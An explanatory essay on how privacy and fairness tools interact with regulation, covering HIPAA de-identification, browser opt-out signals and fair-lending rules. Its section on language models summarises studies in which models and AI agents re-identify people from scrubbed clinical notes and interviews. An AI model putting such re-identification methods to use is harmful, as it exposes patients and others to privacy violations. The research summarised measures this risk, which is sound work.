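# Privacy and fairness tools and the rules around them: did regulation weaken or tighten?

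## How a technical tool can change a rule

Engineers build privacy and fairness tools into data systems to protect the people whose data those systems handle. Some make it harder to identify individuals in published statistics. Others let a web browser refuse tracking, or check whether a model that scores loan applicants treats one group worse than another. Engineers have often had such a tool ready while lawmakers were still debating the problem, and regulators then had to decide what to do about the tool as well as the harm. Did regulation become weaker or stricter as a result?

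In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, removed disparate impact from its lending rule, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice, with no proof of intent required. The change ended a legal duty that had been one of the reasons lenders ran fairness software. In June the Department of Commerce, the parent of the Census Bureau, banned the use of random noise to protect privacy in census statistics in its order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), but the confidentiality laws that the noise had helped the bureau follow remained in force.

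A technical mitigation, or tool for short, is a method or piece of software that reduces the harm from an activity by changing how a system works, while letting the activity continue. A law against publishing census tables would protect privacy, but it is not a tool because it forbids the activity. How much a tool reduces harm depends on how good it is and who sets it up.

### Five relations between a tool and a rule

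Suppose a factory emits 100 kilograms of soot a day, and the town council has been debating a legal limit of 20. An engineer then invents a filter that cuts emissions to 10. Five things can happen next, and all of them have happened with real tools.

The owner may install the filter and promise to keep it, and the council then drops its draft rule. This is *substitution*, which means the council accepts the tool in place of a rule it had proposed or already had in force. As long as the filter stays on, the air is cleaner than the limit would have made it. If the owner removes the filter one winter to save on cleaning, the townspeople have no law requiring the owner to put it back.

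Or the council may require the filter in the factory's operating licence. A court settlement with neighbours could also require it. *Incorporation* covers any rule, settlement or licence that requires the tool or a number it produces, such as a daily reading from the filter's gauge. Incorporation gives the filter legal force but ties the licence to one device, so an engineer with a better one must first persuade the council to amend it.

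Under an *exemption*, the limit of 20 stays on the books but stops applying, wholly or partly, to factories with an approved filter. They might escape the limit itself, or only the weekly measurements that go with it. The effect depends on which filters the council approves. If its list includes one that clogs after a month, a factory exempt from the limit could lawfully put out 60 kilograms a day. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, mention a similar scheme, a Federal Highway Administration pilot of the late 1990s that offered more flexible rules to "exemplary" trucking companies. Those companies earned relief by their record, whereas a factory with an approved filter earns it by using the tool, whatever its record turns out to be.

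Now suppose that the council passes the limit but does not say how to meet it. The owner can fit the filter, burn cleaner fuel or run fewer shifts. The filter is then a *compliance method*, one way to meet an existing duty that does not name it. It has no legal status of its own, but its existence may still matter a good deal, because a council will find it easier to pass a limit that the factory can afford to meet.

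Finally, the council may forbid the filter, perhaps because it sheds fibres into the river. A *prohibition* can leave the soot limit in place, so the owner has to meet it some other way, or the council may drop the limit too. The census order is a prohibition that leaves the duty in place. Agencies must still protect confidentiality, but they must now do so by publishing coarser figures or, as a last resort, withholding them.

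A tool can move through several of these relations over time, and it can have different relations to different laws at once. The filter could start as a compliance method, be written into the licence ten years later and eventually be banned. If the council instead repeals the limit, the filter remains legal, but the owner no longer has a legal reason to pay for new cartridges. Fairness software is in roughly that position under the new lending rule, at least for loans that no other discrimination law covers.

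### Techniques, results and procedures

A technical tool's effect on a rule depends largely on the type of rule. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes: planning, acting or output.

A design standard, also called technology-based regulation, applies at the acting stage and requires a particular technique. For example, the council orders every factory to fit a certain model of filter. A performance standard applies at the output stage and sets a result, here 20 kilograms of soot a day, but lets the owner choose the method. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the owner to follow a procedure: find out where the soot comes from, write a plan to reduce it and keep records.

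Procedural rules vary widely in how much they require. The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 regulations require meat and poultry plants to identify the points in production where they can control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when it exceeds the limit. The plant chooses the limits and equipment without advance approval, though inspectors can review its plan and records and take samples. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals also requires firms to write a plan, which a state-authorised planner must certify, but it doesn't require them to carry the plan out, and the public cannot read it.

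Disclosure rules are harder to place, and Coglianese and Lazer classify them by purpose. If lawmakers only want the public to have the information, disclosure is the goal, and they can either prescribe the exact label or require that the information reach the public and leave the method open. If they hope that having to collect the figures will change how managers behave, disclosure is an elementary form of management-based rule. A requirement that the factory publish its daily soot reading could serve either purpose.

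Which kind of rule works best depends, on this account, mostly on two things. A performance standard is viable when government can measure the result cheaply. A design standard is viable when firms are alike and their technology is stable, because one prescription will then suit nearly all of them. When neither condition holds, a rule on procedure may be the best option left. Privacy harm is harder to measure than soot, because a person whom a stranger has identified in a published table may never find out, and no instrument records it. This gives lawmakers a reason to require named techniques and procedures in privacy law, even where they would rather require a result.

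Regulators generally prefer to set a required result rather than prescribe a method, at least in the United States. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, presidents since the early 1990s have ordered agencies to use performance standards wherever feasible, and the White House budget office has explained that these let firms reach the objective more cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer point out that under design standards, firms that must invest in one control technology may come to rely on it and neglect changes that would cut pollution at the source.

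Still, Cary Coglianese, who wrote or co-wrote much of this literature, doubts that performance standards are superior except in theory. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, also in The Regulatory Review, he describes the American standard for child-resistant medicine containers. Manufacturers met the standard, but adults also found the containers hard to open, and many left them open, which raised the risk of poisoning it was meant to reduce.

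In practice, the line between requiring a technique and requiring a result is blurry. Coglianese and Nash, summarising a workshop of regulators and researchers, compare two rules about plants beside a railway track. Both set a result, but a rule that vegetation must not become a fire hazard leaves much more to judgment than a rule that it must stay at least three feet from the track. They add that a safety target for a nuclear plant can become prescriptive if the operator must use a particular modelling method to show compliance. The same could happen to a privacy or fairness rule that sets a target and also fixes the formula for calculating it.

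How a tool relates to a rule depends largely on the kind of standard the rule sets. A design standard that names a tool incorporates it by definition. Under a performance standard, the tool is normally a compliance method. Under a procedural rule, the tool can be either, depending on whether the required records include a number that only the tool can produce.

### Four measures of weaker and stricter

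When people say a rule has weakened or tightened, they may mean its text (the wording and any numbers), its coverage (whom and what it applies to), its enforcement (including who checks, how they check and what happens to offenders) or the protection people actually receive. These can change in different directions. A town council could tighten the text of a soot rule by cutting the limit from 20 to 15, while narrowing its coverage by exempting factories with fewer than fifty workers and weakening enforcement by dismissing its only inspector. Residents could then be exposed to more soot or less.

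Changes to a rule's text are the easiest to judge, because anyone can compare the old and new wording. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the lending rule, compares them in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Coverage is harder to judge because other laws may still apply. For example, NCLC notes that mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Enforcement can be judged from inspections, fines and lawsuits. Protection matters most but usually has the worst data, and where nobody has measured it, we can't say whether it weakened or improved.

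European limits on diesel cars show how much the four can differ. The EU cut the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form during combustion and harm health, by 84 per cent for new diesel cars, from 0.50 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 0.08 in 2015, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). But the official test took place in a laboratory, over a fixed cycle of 20 minutes and 11 kilometres. On real roads, cars of the generation with a limit of 0.18 averaged about 0.80, and the next generation, with a limit of 0.08, averaged about 0.45. According to the OECD's *Real-world vehicle emissions*, the limit fell by a factor of five between the first European standard and the fifth, while emissions on the road stayed more or less constant. Carbon dioxide followed a milder version of the pattern, falling almost 31 per cent in the official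 figures from 2001 to 2016 but 9 per cent on the road.

Fraud was part of the explanation. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its vehicles carried software that could recognise a laboratory test, run the emissions controls for the test and switch them off afterwards, so the people who breathed the exhaust got little benefit from the controls. The problem went well beyond Volkswagen. By early 2019 several EU governments had fined manufacturers under commercial or consumer law, but none had imposed a penalty under the vehicle approval rules. The rules had tightened sharply on paper, but protection had improved far less than their text implied because enforcement was weak.

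Then the EU added a test on public roads, with portable measuring equipment on the car, which reduced pollution more than the laboratory test had, even though its limit was looser. The road limit was 0.168 grams, more than twice the laboratory limit, which stayed in force. The Commission had first proposed 0.128, and some researchers argued, with reason, that the legislative process had weakened the reform. Yet by November 2018, 463 types of diesel car from 28 brands had passed, which put them far below the 0.45 that their immediate predecessors averaged. The Court of Auditors credits mainly better exhaust treatment, such as systems that use urea to break down NOx, a compliance method in the sense above. *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), a TU Dresden study that used roadside sensors to measure cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023, concludes that the road tests finally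 brought diesel cars into line, with NOx emissions now close to those of petrol cars.

### What six cases can establish

A tool and a rule visibly interacted in six cases: health records, browser signals, census noise, European data protection, lending, and hiring software together with housing advertisements. This sample is small and hand-picked. It leaves out tools that lawmakers never noticed and problems they settled without any tool, so it probably leans towards the more dramatic outcomes.

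Politics also changed while the technology did. The lending rule and the census order came from the same administration, about six weeks apart, and NCLC describes the lending rule as part of a government-wide effort under an April 2025 executive order to eliminate disparate impact. An administration with that aim would presumably have rewritten the rule whether or not good fairness software existed. When causes overlap like this, a case history can suggest, but not prove, that a tool changed a rule.

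The case that a tool changed a rule is stronger where officials gave the tool as their reason, or where the rule went against the prevailing politics of the time. Comparing cases also helps, because different places sometimes treated the same kind of tool very differently. Experiments on whether voluntary measures reduce people's demand for law offer a cleaner test of cause because they can hold politics constant, but their setting is much more artificial.

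## Health records in the United States: de-identification as an exemption

An American hospital may not publish its patients' records unless it first removes enough detail to hide who the patients are, a process called de-identification. This is the clearest exemption of the six cases, because the federal health privacy rule no longer applies to a record that meets the legal standard, and whoever receives it may copy it, sell it or post it online.

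### The governor's hospital record

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which insures Massachusetts state employees, shared their hospital records with researchers after deleting names and addresses but leaving in each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, doubted that this was enough to hide patients' identities. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney recounts working out in her head that 365 birthdays, two sexes and about 78 years of life give 365 × 2 × 78 = 56,940 possible combinations. The average ZIP code had only about 25,000 people, so many residents probably had a combination that nobody else in their ZIP code shared.

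In 1997 Latanya Sweeney tried to find the de-identified hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, who had collapsed at a graduation ceremony the year before. For $20 she bought the voter list for Cambridge, where he lived, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. Only one voter and one hospital record matched Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, so she concluded that the record was his. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney used the 1990 census to estimate that the same three facts were likely to single out 87 per cent of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, did the same with the 2000 census and got 63 per cent.

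Both figures depend on the attacker having a complete list of residents. In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) objects that Sweeney didn't have one, since the voter list covered about 55 per cent of the people in Cambridge. He puts the chance that no unregistered man in Weld's ZIP code shared his birthday at only 62 per cent. In his view, news coverage made the match certain by giving the hospital, the date and the diagnosis. This is a fair correction to a much-repeated story, but it also suggests that anyone whose hospital stay is public knowledge is easy to find, an idea Sweeney later used in experiments.

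Congress had passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was writing its Privacy Rule when news of the match reached Washington. HHS mentioned Sweeney by name in the preamble, and the simpler of the rule's two routes to de-identification removes the fields she had used, the full birth date and the full ZIP code. This is unusually direct evidence of what influenced the regulator. Deleting names, a method already in use, had failed in public, and HHS wrote a stricter version of it into law. HHS declined to require zero risk, reasoning that this would rule out valuable uses of the data and burden smaller providers for little gain.

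### Safe Harbor and Expert Determination

The exemption is in section 164.514 of title 45 of the federal regulations. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives the text as of July 2026. A hospital can qualify in two ways.

Under Safe Harbor, it removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

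- names, places smaller than a state, and all parts of dates except the year;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses;
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, full-face photographs, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

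The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover, and must otherwise change them to 000. It must put everyone aged 90 or over in a single age group. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training decides that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert documents the methods and results. The regulation does not give a number for "very small".

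Take an invented patient, Ruth Calder, and suppose that a university team studying hip fractures wants her record.

| Field | Hospital's record | After Safe Harbor | After one possible Expert Determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and record number | Ruth Calder, 448210 | Removed | Removed |
| Birth date | 3 February 1932 | "90 or older" | "85 or older" |
| Home | ZIP code 54321 | 543 | State only |
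| Admission | 11 June 2024 | 2024 | June 2024 |
| Diagnoses | Broken hip, rare blood disorder | Unchanged | Broken hip, blood disorder |
| Surgeon | Dr Shah | Unchanged | Removed |
| Note | Fell while feeding her llamas | Probably unchanged | Fell at home |

Most entries in the Safe Harbor column apply the list mechanically. The hospital must remove the patient's birth year because it would reveal that she is over 89. It can keep the surgeon's name, since the Network for Public Health Law (2020) explains that a hospital need not remove the names of its staff. The llamas are harder to classify because no item on the list covers pets or livestock, although a cautious lawyer might call them a unique characteristic. If the hospital knows that the local paper reported the accident, the actual-knowledge condition should stop it from releasing the record in this form.

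The expert starts with what the researchers need, which here includes the month of admission because they want to study seasonal patterns. She then agrees on methods with the hospital, applies them, tests the result and documents the process, following the steps in the Network for Public Health Law's (2020) guide to this route. Under HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, whose risk table the InstaCode Institute reprints, she checks whether the fact in each field stays the same wherever it appears, whether outsiders can look it up, and how sharply it singles someone out. A blood test result may be very distinctive, but few outsiders could look it up, whereas age and address score high on all three. Suppose she finds that Ruth is the only woman over 90 in the file with a broken hip, that blood disorder and a ZIP code beginning 543. She widens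 the categories until, say, eleven patients look alike, though another expert might stop at five.

In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, Safe Harbor is a design standard because it prescribes the technique. Expert Determination is closer to a performance standard with a procedure attached. HHS also created an intermediate category, the limited data set, in which a hospital may keep dates, towns and full ZIP codes. The hospital may share such a file only for research, public health or its own operations, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify anyone. The privacy rule still applies to the file.

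### Measured re-identification rates

Safe Harbor works well against an attacker who knows only demographic facts. Birth year and sex give about 156 combinations, so in an area of 20,000 people roughly 128 share each one. Sweeney estimated that 0.04 per cent of Americans were unique on birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code. Barth-Jones cited this figure to an HHS advisory committee in defence of Safe Harbor (*Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy*, 2016). According to the summary in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, Kwok and Lafky compared 15,000 real Safe Harbor admission records from a regional hospital with 30,000 records from a marketing company. They suspected 20 matches, of which two were correct, or 0.013 per cent of the hospital records.

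Re-identification rates are far higher when the attacker has other information about the patients. Sweeney paid $50 for Washington State's 2011 file of 648,384 hospital stays and searched newspapers for people whose stays had made the news, mostly after car crashes and assaults. She matched 35 of 81 news reports (43 per cent) to one record each, and a third party confirmed all the matches. Some of the records also listed diagnoses unrelated to the reported incident, including drug use and sexually transmitted disease. The file was much more detailed than Safe Harbor allows, since it gave age in months and full ZIP codes. HIPAA does not bind state agencies that collect such data, and only three of the 33 states that shared or sold these files met its standard.

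In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the test in Maine and Vermont. Using the files as each state released them, they matched 69 of 244 names in Maine and 16 of 47 in Vermont. Cutting the files down to the Safe Harbor standard prevented most of these matches, leaving eight in Maine (about 3 per cent of the names) and five in Vermont (about 11 per cent).

These percentages measure different things. Sweeney's 35 matches were about 0.005 per cent of Washington's records, which is lower than Kwok and Lafky's rate. Her 43 per cent is the chance of finding the record of someone whose accident the attacker has already read about. That is probably the relevant figure when the attacker is an employer, an insurer or a former spouse, but it is a poor measure of the risk from a thief trying to put names to a whole file.

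The highest re-identification rate for data at the Safe Harbor level comes from outside medicine. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, by Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, used a study of pollutants in 50 Californian homes. One team tried to name the residents, and another had the correct names. The attackers combined birth years with details of the houses, such as the number of rooms, which they could look up in property tax records. In one neighbourhood they correctly named 8 of 32 participants (25 per cent). When the team replaced birth years with ranges of 10 or 20 years, the attackers named one. The sample is tiny and the neighbourhoods were known, so the rate can't be applied to hospital files in general, but the result shows how much re-identification depends on fields that Safe Harbor does not require removing.

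### Language models and clinical notes

HHS wrote its list of identifiers with tables in mind, but much of a medical record is free text, where software must find the identifiers before it can remove them. Tools vary in how well they do this. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one trained model found 39 per cent of the names in a set of nursing notes, while older, dictionary-based tools found 97 per cent.

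Even perfect removal of identifiers would leave clues to a patient's identity. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives the example of a children's cancer patient who can be identified from the combination of a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a service date. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured the effect with 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They removed the listed identifiers with a standard program and trained a language model to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighbourhood income, and the month and year of the note. They then searched the hospital's patient database for people who matched the guesses and picked one at random.

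At best, the attack found the right patient 0.34 per cent of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common answers. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 78 at guessing the borough from a scrubbed note and 83 from the full one, so scrubbing lowered its score very little. The attack assumes access to a complete list of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders would have. On the other hand, the model was BERT, a small model from 2018, and it could not search the web.

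Current AI agents can identify people from text. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 fictional interviews about work, each based on a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and asked 15 set-ups of recent models to name the person. The best five succeeded in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. Masking names of people, places and organisations did not help much. In a sample of interviews that were identifiable before masking, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85 per cent. The six strongest set-ups with web access were also right 89 to 97 per cent of the time when they reported high confidence. By contrast, Kwok and Lafky were wrong about 18 of their 20 suspected matches, and an attacker who cannot tell which matches are correct gains little from them. AI agents seem to be removing that protection. Still, the people in *AgentDoxx* had public web pages,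 and most patients leave less information about themselves online, so the rate for clinical notes is probably much lower.

### Research access and an ageing list

Supporters of the exemption argue that medicine learns a great deal from records that hospitals could not share if they had to ask every patient. Researchers around the world use the MIMIC collections, for example, which contain years of intensive-care records that a Boston hospital could release after masking the identifiers. Supporters also say that the famous failures of de-identification were not failures of the HIPAA standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* points out that no expert would regard a file with full birth dates and ZIP codes as de-identified. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical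 free text*, reviewed the evidence on notes and judged the risk very low. But their conclusion applies to text kept in a secure environment where approved researchers work under supervision, which Safe Harbor does not require. The law in Britain and the EU also generally still treats such text as personal data.

Jiang and colleagues argue the opposite. They say policy accepts one method, deleting 18 types of identifier, as a substitute for anonymity, and that this method protects less well as inference improves. The Census Bureau reached a similar conclusion about its own older methods after it reconstructed individual records from published tables. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, an HHS official promised to keep checking that Safe Harbor was robust, and Sweeney asked in reply why HHS didn't release its own data that way.

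HHS has not added an identifier to the list since it published the rule in December 2000. It amended the section in 2002 and 2013. The 2002 amendment made a technical change to the list, which Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* explains let hospitals attach a code for re-identifying records later without breaching the last item. The 2013 amendments dealt with other matters, chiefly fundraising and insurance underwriting. Mondaq's *OCR Issues Guidance on Methods for De-identification of PHI* notes that HHS's 2012 guidance clarified the rule without changing it. Only the ZIP code test changes automatically, because it refers to current census figures. Expert Determination can adapt, since more information becomes reasonably available as the web grows, but a hospital has little reason to pay an expert when the list is free to use and gives a certain result.

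Newer state privacy laws, such as California's Consumer Privacy Act and Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, define data as de-identified when nobody can reasonably link them to a person, rather than by a list of identifiers to remove. They also require the company to take reasonable measures to keep the data that way, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract. Yet both laws exempt patient data that meet the HIPAA standard, so HIPAA's list from 2000 still determines whether most health records count as de-identified. California has gone further by banning most re-identification of such data and requiring contracts for their sale to include the ban. Yoo and colleagues warn that such agreements can backfire, because they stop honest researchers from reporting weaknesses and may not deter a company that stands to profit.

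### The exemption on the four measures

The text of federal law became stricter, going from no general health privacy rule to one with a demanding definition of de-identified data, and then stopped changing. The rule covers less than it appears to, because it does not apply to de-identified records or to the state agencies that sold hospital files. Washington tightened access to its data after Sweeney's experiment, and California also changed its practice, but 28 of the 30 states whose files fell short of HIPAA's standard did not.

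Enforcement is weakest after release. A hospital that wrongly discloses identified records risks heavy fines, but a buyer outside the health system who puts names back on a Safe Harbor file breaches no HIPAA duty. Protection against the attack Sweeney used on Weld improved greatly, but protection against attackers who have news reports, property records or a language model has probably been weakening. The number of patients harmed by re-identification is unknown. Sweeney found no reported privacy violations from any state hospital database, but she could not find out to whom a patient would report one.

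## Browser privacy signals, from P3P to Global Privacy Control

People who browse the web rarely learn which companies hold data about them. A news site may load code from many advertising companies, each of which can store a cookie (a small identifying file) in the visitor's browser and recognise that browser on other sites. Few people have the patience to refuse every cookie individually, so engineers have tried three times to let users state a preference once and have the browser send it to every site. The first two signals had no legal backing, but the third has had it in California since January 2021.

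### P3P and its false policies

In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) as a standard. A site that used P3P published a machine-readable file listing what data it collected, why, who else received the data and how long the site kept them. The browser compared this file with the user's settings. Suppose a user had set her browser to refuse cookies used to profile her. If a shop's file described one cookie that remembered her basket and another that an advertiser used for profiling, the browser would accept the first and block the second without asking her.

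While engineers were still drafting P3P, Congress was considering a general privacy law for the web. Companies that opposed such a law cited P3P and voluntary privacy notices as evidence that they could solve the problem themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, disagreed. In May 2000 its commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for legislation, after a survey found that only a fifth of a random sample of busy sites offered even partial notice, choice, access and security. In October 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request and promised to enforce existing laws more vigorously instead.

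The evidence that P3P caused the reversal is weak, although this looks like substitution. The reversal followed a change of president and came before the W3C had finished the standard. P3P probably gave opponents of a law a useful argument without deciding the outcome.

P3P then failed as a tool, and researchers disagree about why. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, point to the complicated file format and patchy browser support. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes the failure to a lack of enforcement. From 2001, Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, blocked many cookies from outside companies unless they came with a compact policy, a short string of codes summarising how the company used the data. Tens of thousands of sites managed to send one, which suggests that complexity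 could be overcome and that the lack of enforcement mattered more.

But many of these policies were wrong. In 2010 a Carnegie Mellon team led by Pedro Leon collected compact policies from 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176, including those of 21 of the 100 most visited sites. Some were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites had copied the same invalid string from advice on how to get past Internet Explorer's blocking. On its default settings, the browser accepted cookies sent with 98 per cent of the invalid policies. Google and Facebook sent a sentence stating that they had no P3P policy, and the browser accepted their cookies because it ignored codes it did not recognise. The team could detect errors that software can spot, such as contradictory codes, but not false statements in a valid policy, and regulators showed little interest in looking for those.

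### Do Not Track

Do Not Track (DNT), which engineers proposed in 2009, was much simpler. The browser added one line to each request it sent to a site, "DNT: 1" to refuse tracking or "DNT: 0" to allow it. The site did not have to publish anything, but it had to decide how to respond.

FTC staff backed the idea in a December 2010 report. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade groups, pledged at a White House event that its members would honour a browser setting within the year. The Obama administration was then asking Congress for a consumer privacy law, so the industry was again offering a voluntary tool while lawmakers debated legislation.

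The pledge failed because of two disagreements, one about what "track" meant. Advertisers were willing to stop using people's browsing history to choose advertisements but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research, whereas privacy advocates wanted the collection to stop. Zimmeck and colleagues explain that the standard left the definition to companies and regulators, and that the industry largely ignored the signal, citing the lack of a consensus or legal mandate.

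The other disagreement was about defaults. In 2012 Microsoft decided that Internet Explorer would send DNT unless the user turned it off. Advertisers objected that the signal would then express Microsoft's preference rather than the user's, and the alliance told its members that they did not have to honour it. The objection has some force, since a default setting is poor evidence of what a user wants. But the industry also had a commercial reason to object, because honouring DNT cost it little only as long as few people switched it on.

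A 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to DNT, but not to respect it. Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026), in *PrivAudit*, analysed the privacy policies of sites covered by California's later privacy law and found that about 34 per cent said they did not honour DNT and 2 per cent said they did. Disclosure informed users who read the policies, but it evidently did not shame many companies into honouring DNT. The one court ruling that enforced the signal, in Berlin, went against LinkedIn because the company had claimed in its policy to respect it.

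The W3C closed its Do Not Track working group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the signal or planned to. Browser makers have since been removing the setting, and Mozilla refers Firefox users to Global Privacy Control instead.

### Global Privacy Control and the law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically very close to Do Not Track. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests, and code on the page can also check whether the setting is on. GPC has no value for permission, so a browser with it off sends nothing. In W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), the record of a technical review of GPC, one reviewer asks how it differs in function from Do Not Track, and a colleague answers that GPC has a law directly attached to it.

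The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets businesses collect personal data by default but gives residents the right to opt out of its sale or sharing. The state's regulations require businesses to treat a Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal as a valid opt-out request. The CCPA applies to companies doing business in California that have annual revenue of at least $25 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data.

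The statute also settled the argument over definitions that had stalled DNT. Selling means passing personal data to a third party for money or anything else of value. A site therefore sells data under the act if it installs a free analytics program that receives visitors' IP addresses in return for statistics about the site. Sharing means passing data on for targeted advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses. The GPC specification leaves such definitions to lawmakers, so the same signal can have a different legal meaning in each state. Colorado made the signal binding in July 2024, Connecticut in January 2025, New Jersey in July 2025 and Oregon in January 2026.

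The argument over defaults has also become much weaker. Brave and DuckDuckGo, two browsers aimed at people who care about privacy, send GPC by default, much as Internet Explorer once sent DNT. According to the W3C record, Amazon received about 349.5 million requests to opt out of targeted advertising in 2025, most from visits with GPC already on. One person can generate many requests, but few people would have sent them by hand.

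California's first major GPC case was against Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, which paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle claims that it had failed to disclose outside trackers and had ignored the signal. Later cases followed:

- Healthline, a health information site, paid $1.55 million in 2025. It had gone on sharing data about visitors' health-related browsing after they opted out, and its cookie banner falsely claimed to turn tracking off.
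- Tractor Supply, a farm and garden retailer, paid $1.35 million in 2025 in a case that included its failure to honour GPC.
- Disney paid $2.75 million in 2026. It had applied a GPC opt-out only to the device that sent it, even when the user was logged in to an account on several devices.

These are small sums for large companies, but regulators have also moved beyond single cases. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint sweep for sites that ignored GPC (Brann & Isaacson, *States Announce “Sweep” for Global Privacy Control Compliance*, 2025). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance* notes that earlier sweeps produced dozens to hundreds of letters, and that all three states had long since ended the grace periods that let companies fix violations without penalty. Since January 2026 California sites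 must also confirm to users that they have honoured the signal. Grigsby's *GPC Opt Out* (2026) complains that many sites do this with confusing banners, and wonders whether the confusion is deliberate.

The law's text has generally become stricter, but its coverage has not. A 2020 amendment, in force from 2023, raised the threshold for coverage from 50,000 consumers to 100,000, and some sites then stopped offering an opt-out. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) attributes this mainly to companies that the law no longer covered. The same amendment lets a business omit the "Do Not Sell" link from its home page if it respects automated signals. This is an exemption in the sense used for health records, but a narrower one, because the business must still stop selling the user's data.

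From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will also require any business that makes a browser to include a setting for sending an opt-out signal. Chrome and Safari had no such built-in setting as of the spring of 2026, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*, so most people needed an extension or another browser. The act moves California to full incorporation, in which sites must obey the signal and browser makers must supply it, though users will still have to find the setting and turn it on.

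### How many sites obey

Researchers have measured compliance in several ways, with different results. A site that receives GPC has to notify the advertising companies whose code it carries, usually through short text records that their software reads. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, sent the signal to 11,708 sites and checked whether those records changed to "opted out". This shows whether a site passes on the opt-out, but not whether its partners act on it. Dawoud and colleagues visited 998 sites from California, with and without GPC, and counted the advertising cookies that appeared. WebXray, a privacy firm led by a former Google engineer, checked which advertising companies still set cookies after an opt-out (The Markup, *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds*, 2026; 404 Media,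 *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*).

| When | Sites | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 2,429 with a "Do Not Sell" link | 9% respected GPC | *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* |
| December 2023 | 3,226 that sold or shared data and kept an opt-out record | 44% changed every record | Hausladen and colleagues |
| April 2024 | 3,566 of the same kind | 45% changed every record | Hausladen and colleagues |
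| Mid-2025 | 552 covered by the CCPA | 55% fewer targeting cookies | Dawoud and colleagues |
| 2026 | More than 7,000 popular sites | 55% still set advertising cookies | 404 Media |

Compliance has almost certainly risen since 2022, but the table overstates the rise. Only about a third of the sites that sold or shared data kept records that Hausladen and colleagues could read. If 45 per cent of that third fully complied, the team could confirm compliance at only about 15 per cent of all such sites. The rest may have complied in ways the crawler could not detect, or not complied at all.

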